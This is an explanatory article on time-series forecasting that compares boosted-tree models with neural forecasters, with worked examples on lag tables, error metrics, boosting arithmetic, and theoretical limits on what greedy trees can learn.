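# Can tree-based forecasters match neural forecasters without learned representations?

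## Forecasting as a table of columns, and what a learned representation adds

Time-series forecasting means estimating the future values of a quantity from its past values and other relevant data. Shops forecast sales, grid operators forecast electricity load, and hospitals forecast admissions. Two families of machine-learning models are now widely used to forecast many series at once. Boosted trees are sums of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it, and they take as input a fixed table of columns that a person has designed. Neural forecasters are neural networks that map past values to future ones. They can also compute new internal variables from the raw history and use them later in the same calculation. Researchers call these variables a learned representation. Whether boosted trees lose accuracy because they lack a learned representation depends a good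 deal on which columns the table contains.

### From a sales series to a table

Suppose a shop sells 4, 3, 5, 4, 8, 10 and 8 units of item A from Monday to Sunday. The next Monday it cuts the price from $2.00 to $1.50 for two days and sells 11 and then 10 units. On Wednesday, back at full price, it sells 5. Item B is slower and costs $6.00 throughout. It sells 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 3 and 0 units in the first week, then 0 on Monday and 1 on Tuesday. The table has one row per item and date:

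| Item | Date | Lag 1 | Lag 7 | Mean of last 7 days | Price | Weekday | Target: units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 1.50 | Mon | 11 |
| A | Day 9 | 11 | 3 | 7.0 | 1.50 | Tue | 10 |
| A | Day 10 | 10 | 5 | 8.0 | 2.00 | Wed | 5 |
| B | Day 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 6.00 | Mon | 0 |
| B | Day 9 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 6.00 | Tue | 1 |

A lag is the value of the series a fixed number of steps earlier, so lag 7 on a Monday holds the previous Monday's sales. The first week gives no rows because it has no week before it. The rolling mean is an engineered feature, a column computed by a rule fixed before training. Price and weekday are covariates, which are information from outside the series. The table can include their values for the target date because the shop sets its prices and knows the calendar in advance.

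Once the table exists, forecasting is an ordinary regression that predicts the last column from the others. Only the lag and rolling columns carry information about the order of the days. März and Rasul (2024) point out in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* that boosted trees treat a lag like any other input and have no built-in handling of trend or season.

Tables used in practice have the same shape but more columns. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, built one row per item, store and period from four public retail data sets, including M5, which holds daily Walmart sales of 3,049 items in 10 stores. They gave LightGBM, a widely used boosted-tree implementation, lagged sales, rolling averages, the recent spread of sales, the price relative to the item's highest recent price, the calendar, the promotion plan and a label for the item. Two years of history produce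 up to 2.2 million rows per store.

The choice of columns can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In *Do We Really Need Deep Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Elsayed, Thyssens and colleagues (2021) tested the same tree method on hourly electricity data with two sets of columns. With calendar columns alone, the total absolute error was 28.8% of total consumption. Adding a window of recent values to each row, with one column per lag, reduced the error to 8.9%.

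### One model for many series

Items A and B sit in one table, so a single model, which forecasters call a global model, can learn from both. *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods* (2022) calls a model local if its parameters are estimated from a single series. A local model for item B would have two rows to learn from, whereas a global model can learn the effect of a Saturday or a price cut from thousands of other items.

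In principle, pooling does not force one pattern on every series. In *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020), Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved that for any set of series, some global model reproduces the forecasts of any collection of local ones. The total complexity of local models grows with the number of series while a global model's stays fixed, so the global model can be more complex than any single local model. The theorem guarantees that such a model exists, but not that training will find it, and many practitioners choose something between one global model and a separate model for each series. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020), written by the competition's organizers, reports that the winner fitted separate LightGBM models for each store, each store and category, and each store and department.

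### Forecasting several steps ahead

Shops usually need forecasts for more than the next day. The M5 competition required forecasts for 28 days, and the lag 1 column, which holds the previous day's sales, can be filled in only for the first of them.

The recursive strategy forecasts one day, enters the forecast into the table as though it were a sale, and then forecasts the next day. If the model forecasts 5 units of item A for Thursday, Friday's row has 5 in its lag 1 column and a rolling mean of 8.1, computed partly from real sales and partly from forecasts. From the eighth day ahead, the lag 7 column also holds forecasts. Errors in earlier forecasts therefore carry into later ones, which *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) gives as the strategy's main weakness. How much this hurts accuracy varies a lot. *Global tree forecasters collapse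 at the hierarchical aggregate* (2026) reports tests on M5 sales regrouped by month, using tree models already corrected for a separate failure. XGBoost, another boosted-tree library, had an error of 6.3% on total sales one month ahead and 10.3% when run recursively for twelve months. LightGBM's error rose from 14.1% to 45.1%, though its recursive result varied widely between random seeds.

The direct strategy does not use its own forecasts as inputs. Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate model for each step, while Iyer and Dabbeeru trained a single model that used only lags at least as long as the horizon. For a 28-day forecast, the single model must discard lag 1 and lag 7, the most recent information in the table. Separate models can keep those lags, but they forecast each day independently of the others.

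Recursive and direct forecasting can also be combined. The "rectify" strategy in *Stratify* (2024) makes a recursive forecast and then trains direct models to correct it. The M5 winner averaged recursive and direct models, after finding in validation that the recursive ones were more accurate on average but less stable. Neural forecasters often avoid the choice by outputting the whole horizon in a single pass, as all nine architectures in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) do.

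### Thresholds and hidden layers

A decision tree splits the rows of the table by comparing one column at a time with a threshold. On the five rows above, a small tree might first test whether the price is below $1.75. The two rows that pass sold 11 and 10 units. For the other three, it tests whether the mean of the last 7 days is above 4, which separates item A's Wednesday from the two rows of item B. Each end point, or leaf, predicts the average target of its training rows, so this tree can output only 10.5, 5 or 0.5. For item A's Thursday row, with a price of $2.00 and a rolling mean of 8.0, it predicts 5. Boosting sums the predictions of hundreds of such trees, which gives many more distinct values, but every test still compares a supplied column with a threshold.

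A hidden layer in a neural network works differently. Each of its units takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function:

$$z_k = \sigma(w_{k1}x_1 + w_{k2}x_2 + \dots + w_{kp}x_p + b_k)$$

Here the $x$ are the inputs, $\sigma$ might be "replace negative numbers with zero", and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. With a weight of 1 on lag 1, −1 on the rolling mean and 0 elsewhere, the unit gives 2, 4 and 2 for item A's three rows and 0 for item B's. It measures how far yesterday's sales ran above the recent average. Training can find this quantity even though the table has no column for it. The next layer can combine $z_k$ with price and pass the result to the layer after that. A tree can only approximate the same difference in steps, using separate thresholds on lag 1 and on the mean. If someone suspects that the difference matters and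 adds it as a column, the tree needs only one threshold.

### The claim in a weak and a strong form

März and Rasul write that tree-based models "cannot generate new features that are not present in the original input", whereas deep networks learn abstract representations. They add that trees excel at modeling relationships among the features they receive. They do not claim that trees therefore forecast worse, which would need separate evidence.

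The weak form of the claim is that boosted trees build no new variables that later parts of the model reuse, and the strong form is that this makes them forecast less accurately than neural forecasters.

We can settle the weak form by reading the algorithm, and the important word in it is "reuse". Taken literally, the sentence from März and Rasul goes slightly too far, because the second leaf of the small tree above marks rows "at full price with a recent average above 4", a combination that no column held. But later trees cannot split on that mark. They see the original columns again, along with the remaining error. In März and Rasul's own hybrid model, the trees' outputs do become inputs to a small neural network.

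The strong form is about accuracy, so only forecasts can test it, but a gap between two models may have causes unrelated to representations. A tree that predicts leaf averages cannot forecast above the highest sales in its training data, so it will fall short on a fast-growing series whatever its columns contain. Uneven tuning or unequal inputs can also produce a gap. März and Rasul gave their tree models summary statistics for each series but withheld them from the neural models, reasoning that neural forecasters do not commonly use them. That choice is defensible, but it means their tables compare combinations of model and features.

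Iyer and Dabbeeru's results show how much a single column can affect a tree-based forecaster. They tuned LightGBM and a neural model, which carries a learned state for each item, with the same search procedure. The two performed similarly on items that both had trained on. On existing items held out of training, the neural model's scaled error rose by at most 0.040, while LightGBM's rose by up to 0.311 with the item label as a column and by at most 0.061 without it. The larger increase therefore gives less support to the strong form than it seems to. Even without the label, LightGBM trailed the neural model on four of five data sets. Iyer and Dabbeeru did not run their network without its learned state, so their experiment cannot show whether that state accounts for the remaining gap.

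The most direct tests of the strong form change one thing at a time. Removing the engineered columns from a tree model measures how much they contributed to its accuracy, and adding a neural network's learned variables as columns measures how much accuracy the trees gain from them. If trees with good columns match well-tuned neural forecasters on the same series, the strong form is false for that kind of data, though the weak form is still true.

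### How to measure the error

In the formulas below, $y_t$ is the actual value in period $t$, $\hat y_t$ is the forecast for that period, $T$ is the last period of the history, and $H$ is the number of periods forecast.

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a series' average error by the average error of a naive forecast on its own history:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

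The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides a forecast's mean absolute error by the naive method's mean absolute one-step error on the history, so a value of 2 means errors about twice as large. The naive forecast repeats the value from $m$ periods earlier, for example 12 for monthly data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE, with $m=1$, because percentage errors become infinite or undefined when actual values are zero. März and Rasul's MASE column instead divides by the error of an automatic exponential-smoothing model, so its values are not comparable with standard MASE values.

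The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE), which some papers call normalized deviation, pools all series before dividing:

$$\text{WAPE} = \frac{\sum|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\sum|y_t|}$$

Large series dominate WAPE. Suppose one item sells 100 units and the forecast misses by 10, while another sells 1 unit and the forecast is 0. WAPE is 11/101, or 10.9%, and the complete miss on the second item adds only about one percentage point. Averaging MASE over series weights each series equally.

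M5 used squared errors. For each series, the root mean squared scaled error is

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}$$

with the denominator counted only from the first sale onward. The weighted version, $\text{WRMSSE}=\sum_i w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i$, weights each series $i$ by its recent dollar sales. M5 applied it at twelve levels, from single items in single stores up to the total for all ten stores, and gave each level equal weight.

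Item B shows why the organizers preferred squared error. It sold 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 3 and 0 units in its first week. A forecast of zero every day has a total absolute error of 7, and a forecast of 1, the true average, has 10, so absolute error favors the forecast that would leave the shelf empty. With squared error the totals are 25 and 18, and the average scores better. Iyer and Dabbeeru saw the same effect with TimesFM, a neural forecaster pretrained on many outside series. Its median forecasts fell well below M5's total sales, so they used its mean forecasts instead.

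Some forecasters output a range of quantiles instead of one number. The quantile loss at level $q$ is

$$\rho_q(y,\hat y) = \begin{cases} 2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if sales reach or exceed the forecast} \\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if sales fall short of it} \end{cases}$$

If the 90% quantile forecast is 10 units, the quantile loss is 9 when actual sales are 15 and 1 when they are 5, because sales should rarely exceed that quantile. At $q=0.5$ the loss is the absolute error. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, sums the loss over nine quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9 and scales it as in MASE.

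Their benchmark also needs a way to combine tasks. Let $E_{rj}$ be the error of model $j$ on task $r$, with $R$ tasks and $M$ models. The win rate is the share of contests that a model wins against the other models across all tasks, with a tie counting as half:

$$W_j=\frac{1}{R(M-1)}\sum_{r}\sum_{k\neq j}\left(\mathbb 1[E_{rj}<E_{rk}]+\tfrac12\mathbb 1[E_{rj}=E_{rk}]\right)$$

It ignores the size of each win, and it shifts whenever someone adds a model to the benchmark. The skill score measures size, against a fixed baseline $\beta$ that repeats the last season's values:

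$$S_j = 1-\exp\left(\frac1R\sum_r \log\frac{E_{rj}}{E_{r\beta}}\right)$$

Shchur and colleagues clip each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. A score of 0.3 means that errors are 30% lower than the baseline's on a geometric average, so halving the error on one task cancels out doubling it on another.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On *fev-bench*, the boosted-tree library CatBoost beat the Temporal Fusion Transformer, a neural forecaster trained separately on each task, when scored by MASE, with a win rate of 52.4% against 45.7% and a skill score of 23.7% against 20.5%. By scaled quantile loss, the neural model led, with a win rate of 51.4% against 34.4% and a skill score of 32.2% against 23.0%. Shchur and colleagues ran their tree models only recursively, so the scores reflect that strategy as well as the trees.

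## What a boosted tree computes from the columns it is given

The five rows for items A and B are enough to run boosting by hand. Training starts from one constant forecast, here the average target of 5.4 units, which leaves errors of 5.6, 4.6, −0.4, −5.4 and −4.4. It then fits a small tree to those errors, adds the tree's output to the forecast, recomputes the errors and fits the next tree to them.

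### Choosing splits and filling leaves

Two formulas govern each tree. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, write them in terms of $g_i$ and $h_i$, the first and second derivatives of row $i$'s loss with respect to its current forecast. For the loss $\frac12(y-\hat y)^2$, $g_i$ is minus the remaining error and $h_i$ is 1. If $G$ and $H$ are the sums of these over the rows in a leaf, the best value for that leaf to output is

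$$w^* = -\frac{G}{H+\lambda}$$

With squared error this is the sum of the remaining errors divided by the number of rows plus $\lambda$, a penalty that pulls the values of small leaves toward zero. To compare splits, give any group of rows the score $S = G^2/(H+\lambda)$, which is high when the errors in the group are large and point the same way. The gain from splitting a node into a left and a right part is

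$$\text{gain} = \frac{S_{\text{left}}+S_{\text{right}}-S_{\text{node}}}{2}-\gamma$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed charge for each extra leaf. Trying every possible tree would take far too long, so training is greedy. It sorts each column, scans the possible thresholds, takes the split with the largest gain and repeats the search inside each part.

With $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set to zero, a threshold of $1.75 on price, which separates the two price-cut days from the rest, has a gain of 43.4. Thresholds on several columns can separate item A from item B, with a gain of 40.0. The first tree therefore splits on price, and its leaves hold 5.1 and −3.4. Boosting adds only a fraction of each tree's output, set by the learning rate, so that later trees have something left to correct. The table uses a rate of 0.5, although 0.1 or less is common in practice.

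| Row | Units sold | Start | After tree 1 | After tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Mon | 11 | 5.4 | 7.95 | 9.02 |
| A, Tue | 10 | 5.4 | 7.95 | 9.02 |
| A, Wed | 5 | 5.4 | 3.70 | 4.77 |
| B, Mon | 0 | 5.4 | 3.70 | 2.10 |
| B, Tue | 1 | 5.4 | 3.70 | 2.10 |

After the first tree, splitting by item becomes better than splitting by price, with a gain of 17.1 against 10.8, so the second tree splits by item. The total squared error falls from 101.2 to 36.2 after the first tree and to 10.6 after the second. The forecast for item A on Thursday at full price is the starting constant plus half of one leaf value from each tree, or 5.4 − 1.7 + 1.07 = 4.77.

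The split search only sorts and compares values, so it depends on their order within a column, not their spacing. Replacing lag 7 with its logarithm leaves every possible split of the training rows unchanged. An engineered feature helps a tree only if it puts the rows in an order that no existing column gives.

### Leaves as features

A finished boosted model is a weighted sum of yes-or-no variables, one for each leaf of each tree:

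$$\hat y(x) = c + \eta\sum_k\sum_j w_{kj}\,\mathbb 1[x \in R_{kj}]$$

Here $c$ is the starting constant, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $R_{kj}$ is the region of leaf $j$ in tree $k$, a box bounded by thresholds on columns. Training chooses the boxes, so boosted trees learn features in that limited sense.

After training, no tree in a boosted model uses another tree's output, so the trees can run in any order or in parallel, and the model adds their outputs at the end. The second layer of a neural network cannot run before the first because it uses the first layer's output.

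A forecasting model might use the average of the last 28 days, for example, both as a base level and as a reference for whether yesterday was unusual. A neural network can compute the average once and pass it to every later unit. A boosted model without a column for this average has to approximate it from thresholds on separate lags, and has to do so again in every tree where the average matters.

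### An average of 28 lags

A worked case shows how expensive the approximation is. Suppose the target is exactly the mean of 28 lags, and the lags are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The target's variance is then 1/28, or 0.0357. Split the rows at the median of one lag. In the upper half that lag averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.80, and the other 27 still average zero, so the target averages 0.80/28 = 0.0285. In the lower half it averages −0.0285. The split explains a variance of $0.0285^2$, and as a share of the target's variance that is

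$$\frac{2/\pi}{28} \approx 2.3\%$$

If the table has a column holding the 28-day mean, a median split on that column explains $2/\pi$, or about 64%.

The small gain is a practical problem because it is hard to distinguish from noise during training. If the 28-day mean accounts for 40% of the variance of tomorrow's sales, a split on the mean explains about 25% of that variance, while a split on one lag explains 0.9%. With 500 rows, the best threshold among several columns of pure noise will often explain at least 0.9%.

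Real lags are not independent, and this softens the result a good deal. If every pair of lags has correlation $\rho$, the share explained by one median split becomes

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1+27\rho}{28}$$

which is 33% at $\rho=0.5$ and 58% at $\rho=0.9$. When a series moves slowly, any recent value is a decent stand-in for the average. A supplied rolling mean should therefore matter most for series whose values jump about from day to day, such as the slow-selling item B.

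### The limit on a single tree

A single tree that split every one of the 28 lags at its median would need $2^{28}$ leaves, about 268 million. Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, turned this kind of waste into a theorem. They considered additive functions, which are sums of separate functions of single columns:

$$f(x)=\sum_j \phi_j(x_j)$$

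The mean of 28 lags is one of these. Their theorem concerns any tree that cuts the space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes and predicts the average target in each box. It assumes that:

- each $\phi_j$ has a continuous derivative, and $s$ of them have a slope of at least $\beta_0$ in absolute value over some interval;
- the columns have a continuous joint distribution, the noise has constant variance $\sigma^2$, and no box is so small that it would expect less than one of the $n$ training rows;
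- the tree is "honest", meaning that one sample sets the boxes and a separate one sets the averages.

When the slope condition holds over the whole range of every relevant column, and $q_{\min}$ is the lowest density of the columns on the unit cube, the expected squared error is at least

$$s\left(\frac{\beta_0^2\,q_{\min}}{12}\right)^{\frac{s}{s+2}}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{4n}\right)^{\frac{2}{s+2}}$$

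As the data grow, the error therefore shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(s+2)}$. The exponent comes from a rough count. Cutting each of the $s$ relevant columns into $k$ intervals makes $k^s$ boxes. The variation of $f$ inside a box falls as $1/k^2$, but each box has its own average, and the noise in those averages adds an error proportional to $k^s/n$. These two errors balance when $k^{s+2}$ is about $n$, which gives an error of about $n^{-2/(s+2)}$.

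Methods designed for additive functions do far better than a single tree. Tan and colleagues give the best achievable rate as the larger of $s\log(d/s)/n$, the error from having to find the $s$ relevant columns among $d$, and $s/n^{2/3}$. With 28 lags, halving the error takes about 33,000 times as much data for a single tree at its limiting rate, and about 2.8 times as much for a method at the $n^{-2/3}$ rate. If the only column is the 28-day mean, then $s=1$ and a well-chosen tree also reaches $n^{-2/3}$.

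The constants in the bound are also large enough to matter. By the formula, a single honest tree trained on a million rows leaves at least 45% of the target's predictable variance unexplained when its inputs are 28 independent lags spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise variance equals the predictable variance.

The loss comes from averaging only within each box. Rows in other boxes contain information about the effect of lag 5, for example, but the tree doesn't use them. Greedy training is not the cause, because the bound holds even if someone who knows the true function draws the boxes. Honesty is an idealization, since the usual libraries use the same rows to choose boxes and leaf values. In simulations with 10 or 20 relevant columns out of 50, Tan and colleagues found that ordinary trees had larger errors than honest ones but improved at a similar rate.

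### Why a sum of trees does better

Boosting removes much of the waste. A tree with one split on lag 1 uses all the rows to estimate lag 1's effect, the next tree does the same for lag 2, and their sum includes both effects. In the Gaussian example, 28 such trees, one per lag and with 56 leaves in total, explain 28 × 2.3%, or 64%, of the target's variance. Splitting each lag at its three quartiles raises the share to 86% but takes 84 splits, while a supplied 28-day mean needs only three splits to reach the same share.

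*Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) generalizes this argument. If the true function is a sum of $K$ parts that depend on separate, independent groups of columns, some sum of trees has an error of order $K n^{-2/(d_{\max}+2)}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the number of columns in the largest group. In a purely additive function, each group has one column, so the rate is again $n^{-2/3}$.

The escape is only partial. The guarantee assumes that an oracle chooses the structure of the trees, whereas boosting has to find it from noisy gains of the kind worked out above. Practical libraries also usually grow trees with many leaves, which split the rows by combinations of columns whether or not those columns interact. The simulations by Tan and colleagues did not include boosting, but they did include random forests, which average many varied trees. As the data grew, the forests improved much faster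 than single trees but still well below the best achievable rate.

Sums of one-split trees also cannot fit a function that is not additive. The difference between two lags is additive, but its absolute value is not. For two independent lags spread evenly between 0 and 1, no sum of functions of the separate lags can explain more than 20% of the variance of $|x_1-x_2|$. Explaining the rest requires trees that split on both lags, with boxes that follow a diagonal ridge. A ten-by-ten grid of boxes leaves 2.8% of the variance unexplained, and a tree given the absolute difference as a column does about as well with eight leaves. Ratios, such as yesterday's sales relative to last week's, are not additive either, because the effect of one lag depends on the size of the other. XOR-like functions, in which neither column is informative alone, are harder still because greedy training may never make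 the first split.

*An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling* (Heaton, 2017) tested whether standard models could reproduce engineered features, using generated data sets in which the target was itself such a feature. A boosted model with 100 trees, each up to ten levels deep, reproduced logarithms, powers, differences and simple ratios, though a random forest did better on the ratios. The boosted model failed on a count of how many of 50 columns exceeded a threshold, and on a ratio of two differences. A neural network reproduced the count but failed on both kinds of ratio, so neural networks are not always better at this.

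Heaton attributes the failure on counts to the number of branches a tree would need for every combination of the 50 columns. That argument fits a single tree better than a boosted sum of trees, since a count is additive and 50 one-split trees can represent it exactly. A more likely cause is his pass mark, a mean squared error of at most 0.05. That is about 0.02% of the variance of a count that runs up to 50 but 30% of the variance of a difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, so his test of counts was far stricter than his test of differences. The result on ratios is more informative, because 0.05 is about 3% of their variance. With enough data and deep trees, boosting can approximate a ratio of two clean columns without being given the ratio as a column.

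### Columns that mean something on their own

Axis-aligned splits are an advantage on many tables, despite the apparent handicap described so far. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared three tree methods with four neural networks on 45 data sets, using training sets of at most 10,000 rows. They tuned every model with about 400 random configurations per data set. Trees led at every tuning budget.

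One experiment on why the trees were more accurate rotated the columns of the classification tables that contained only numbers. A rotation replaces each column with a weighted mixture of all of them, so a column that held age might become 0.3 times age minus 0.5 times income, plus terms for the other columns. This loses no information and keeps the distances between rows the same. The accuracy of a ResNet, a neural network made of standard hidden layers with shortcuts between them, hardly changed. The trees lost enough accuracy to fall behind the networks.

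A standard neural network first mixes its inputs with learned weights, so it can start equally well from the original columns or from mixtures of them. A tree can only split on one of the given columns at a time. When a column such as price or age matters by itself, that restriction saves the tree from searching for useful mixtures and makes useless columns easy to ignore. Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns with little effect on the accuracy of boosted trees. They also cite Andrew Ng's 2004 proof that any learner unaffected by rotation of its inputs needs, in the worst case, an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.

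A forecasting table contains both kinds of column. Price, promotion and weekday are each meaningful on their own. The 28 noisy lags are more like rotated data, because the useful quantity is a linear combination of all of them. Up to a constant factor, a 28-day mean is one axis of a rotated version of the lag columns, so adding the mean as a column gives the tree the useful axis directly. Grinsztajn and colleagues excluded time series from their data sets, so applying their result to lags is an inference from the mechanism.

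Later benchmarks no longer show a general lead for trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker et al., 2025) tested 16 models on 51 data sets. With ordinary tuning, CatBoost ranked first. With each model's best configurations also averaged, the neural network TabM ranked first and LightGBM second. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao et al., 2026) ran models at their default settings on a much larger and less carefully selected collection. Of the 1,815 data sets that all the models could handle, boosted trees did best on 31.6%, neural networks trained on each data set on 33.9%, and TabPFN on 34.5%. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a network pretrained on millions of synthetic tables that takes the training rows as input and needs no refitting. Trees tended to win where columns had skewed distributions, as one would expect, because they use only the order of values.

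Which model does best also depends on the size of the table and how the test rows are sampled. *Beyond IID* (2026) covers 142 data sets, including some in which the test rows come from a later period or from groups absent in training, such as a new hospital. Tabular foundation models were competitive up to 100,000 training rows, but tuned trees and neural networks beat them on larger tables and on unseen groups. Once the analysis controlled for size, the foundation models were no longer at a significant disadvantage on data split by time. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, ranks the company's new model first overall on the same benchmark, but tuned plain neural networks kept the lead on grouped, temporal and large data sets. Retail tables are among the large ones, with up to two million rows per store in Iyer and Dabbeeru's study.

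None of these benchmarks settles the forecasting question, because each gives all models a ready-made table. Erickson and colleagues add that feature engineering, which they did not test, could change their ranking. The benchmarks do show that by 2026 trees no longer had a dependable advantage even on the kind of data where they were once the default choice.

### Constant leaves and rising series

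Adding lags and averages to the table does not remove the ceiling on a single tree's forecasts. Suppose a series rises by 10 a month from 100 to 450, and a tree is trained to predict each value from the one before. The training targets run from 110 to 450. Each leaf outputs the average of some of these targets, so no forecast can exceed 450. If the last leaf holds the final three rows, the forecast is 440 for every future month, although the true value six months ahead is 510. A random forest averages such trees, so it has the same ceiling.

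A boosted sum adds corrections instead of averaging targets, so it can go above the training maximum, for instance by adding the usual effect of a price cut to an already high base level. It still cannot follow the trend. The largest value of lag 1 in training is 440, so the highest threshold in any tree lies below that. A lag of 450 and a lag of 4,500 fall into the same leaf of every tree and produce the same forecast. Adding a column for the date does not help, because all future dates also lie beyond the last threshold.

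The usual fix is to change the target. If the tree predicts the monthly change, every training target is 10, every leaf outputs 10, and six steps from 450 give 510. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (Martínez and Frías, 2026) compares this differencing with two ways of rescaling each row. The additive version subtracts the mean of the row's lags from the target and adds it back after forecasting. With three lags, the next value in the example is always 20 above their mean, so the forecast again reaches 510. The multiplicative version divides by the mean instead, which suits exponential growth. It overshoots on this straight line, reaching 516 after six months with the ratio from the last training row and more with ratios from earlier rows.

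They tested these repairs on the 23,000 yearly series of the M4 forecasting competition, with five lags and a horizon of six years. The scores are MASE with $m=1$:

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Tree on unchanged values | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| Tree on differences | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Tree, lags and target divided by the mean of the lags | 4.56 | 3.30 |
| Tree, mean of the lags subtracted from lags and target | 3.39 | 2.47 |
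| Random forest, same subtraction | 3.17 | 2.28 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.44 | 2.33 |

The test values went outside the historical range in about 76% of these series, which explains why the results in the first row are so poor. Subtracting the mean more than halved the tree's average error and brought it level with exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. Martínez and Frías left out boosting because it needs careful tuning, so the gains may differ in size for boosted trees, even though their leaves are also constant.

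Differencing also has drawbacks. If the tree estimates the monthly change as 12 instead of 10, the forecast is 12 too high after six months. On a series with no trend and independent noise, the differences have twice the variance of the original values, so the tree has a noisier target. Martínez and Frías differenced only the series for which a statistical test recommended it, but the gap between the mean and the median score suggests that differencing still failed badly on some of them.

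In a global model, the range of sales across the whole table sets the ceiling on predictions. A small item whose sales double can still fall within the range set by larger items, and the model can learn from their rows. The total over all items has no larger series to learn from. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) plots M5's total daily sales, finds a clear upward trend over 1,941 days and warns that tree models may be unsuitable for forecasting that total directly.

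Another common fix is to fit a separate trend and seasonal model to each series and train the trees only on the remainder. März and Rasul object that this works poorly for series without a clear trend or season, becomes hard to maintain across many series, and prevents the trend models from learning across series. Their Hyper-Trees and trees with linear functions in their leaves both avoid the separate step by changing what the leaves output.

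## Which interactions tree training can find, and how network training compares

Coarse leaves and fixed ceilings make a tree's forecasts less accurate even when it splits on the right columns. Greedy training can also miss the right columns, because it picks the split with the largest immediate gain, and some columns have no gain until the tree has split on another one.

Suppose a series continues its last move when trading is busy and reverses it when trading is quiet:

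| Last move ($x_1$) | Trading ($x_2$) | Next move ($y$) |
|---|---|---|
| Up (+1) | Busy (+1) | Up (+1) |
| Up (+1) | Quiet (−1) | Down (−1) |
| Down (−1) | Busy (+1) | Down (−1) |
| Down (−1) | Quiet (−1) | Up (+1) |

The target is the product $y=x_1x_2$, which computer scientists call XOR, or the parity of two columns. If the four cases are equally common, splitting on the last move produces two groups that both average zero, so the gain is zero. The same is true of splitting on trading. Splitting on one column and then the other fits the target perfectly with four leaves, but at the first step both columns have the same gain as an irrelevant one. In a real sample, every column has a small gain by chance, and greedy training splits on the column with the largest.

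Trees can therefore represent the function easily. According to *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (2024), boosted trees need a depth of about $n$ to capture an interaction among $n$ columns, so XOR needs a depth of two. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (2026) describes the class of functions that sums of trees of a given depth can represent, and finds that it stops growing once the depth reaches twice the number of columns. Boosted trees in common use are deep enough for most interactions of interest, so the open question is which of those interactions greedy training finds.

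### The merged staircase property

Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators*, answered this for an idealized table. It has $d$ independent columns, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the target depends on only $s$ of them. Any function of such columns is a weighted sum of products in exactly one way:

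$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\alpha_i\prod_{j\in S_i}x_j$$

Here each $S_i$ is a set of columns and each weight $\alpha_i$ is not zero. The function has the merged staircase property if its terms can be put in an order such that

$$\left|S_i\setminus(S_1\cup\dots\cup S_{i-1})\right|\le 1\quad\text{for every } i$$

In words, each term brings in at most one column that no earlier term contains.

The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2x_3$ has the property. Its first two terms add one new column each, and the third adds only $x_3$. A greedy tree can also find the columns in this order. At the root, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each explain a third of the variance and $x_3$ explains none. Once the tree has split on $x_1$ and $x_2$, all the variance left in each group comes from $x_3$, so the next split finds it. The function $x_1x_2$ lacks the property because its only term adds two new columns at once.

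Without the property, the number of rows a greedy tree needs grows exponentially with $d$, but with it, a number proportional to $2^s\log d$ is enough as long as the weights do not cancel exactly. For example, $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2+x_2x_3$ has the property, but among the rows with $x_1=-1$, the second and third terms cancel and leave $-1+x_2x_3$, which is XOR again. Almost any change to the weights would prevent this.

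The tree with the lowest training error among all trees of depth $s$ needs only about $2^s\log d$ rows in either case. That many rows therefore contain enough information to learn XOR, and the exponential row requirement comes from the greedy search.

A function with this property can still be hard to learn. The 28-day mean has the property because each of its terms is a single lag, but the factor $2^s$ gives the 268 million leaves counted earlier. Klusowski (2021), in *Universal Consistency of Decision Trees in High Dimensions*, proved that greedy trees eventually learn sparse additive functions, even when the number of columns grows exponentially with the number of rows.

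### Why the pair stays hidden

The proof for XOR deletes either $x_1$ or $x_2$ from the table. The target is then unrelated to the remaining columns, so a greedy tree picks them in random order. A tree trained on the full table makes the same choices as the trees trained without $x_1$ and without $x_2$ until it happens to pick one of those two columns. Tan and his coauthors call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since each column becomes useful only below a split on the other.

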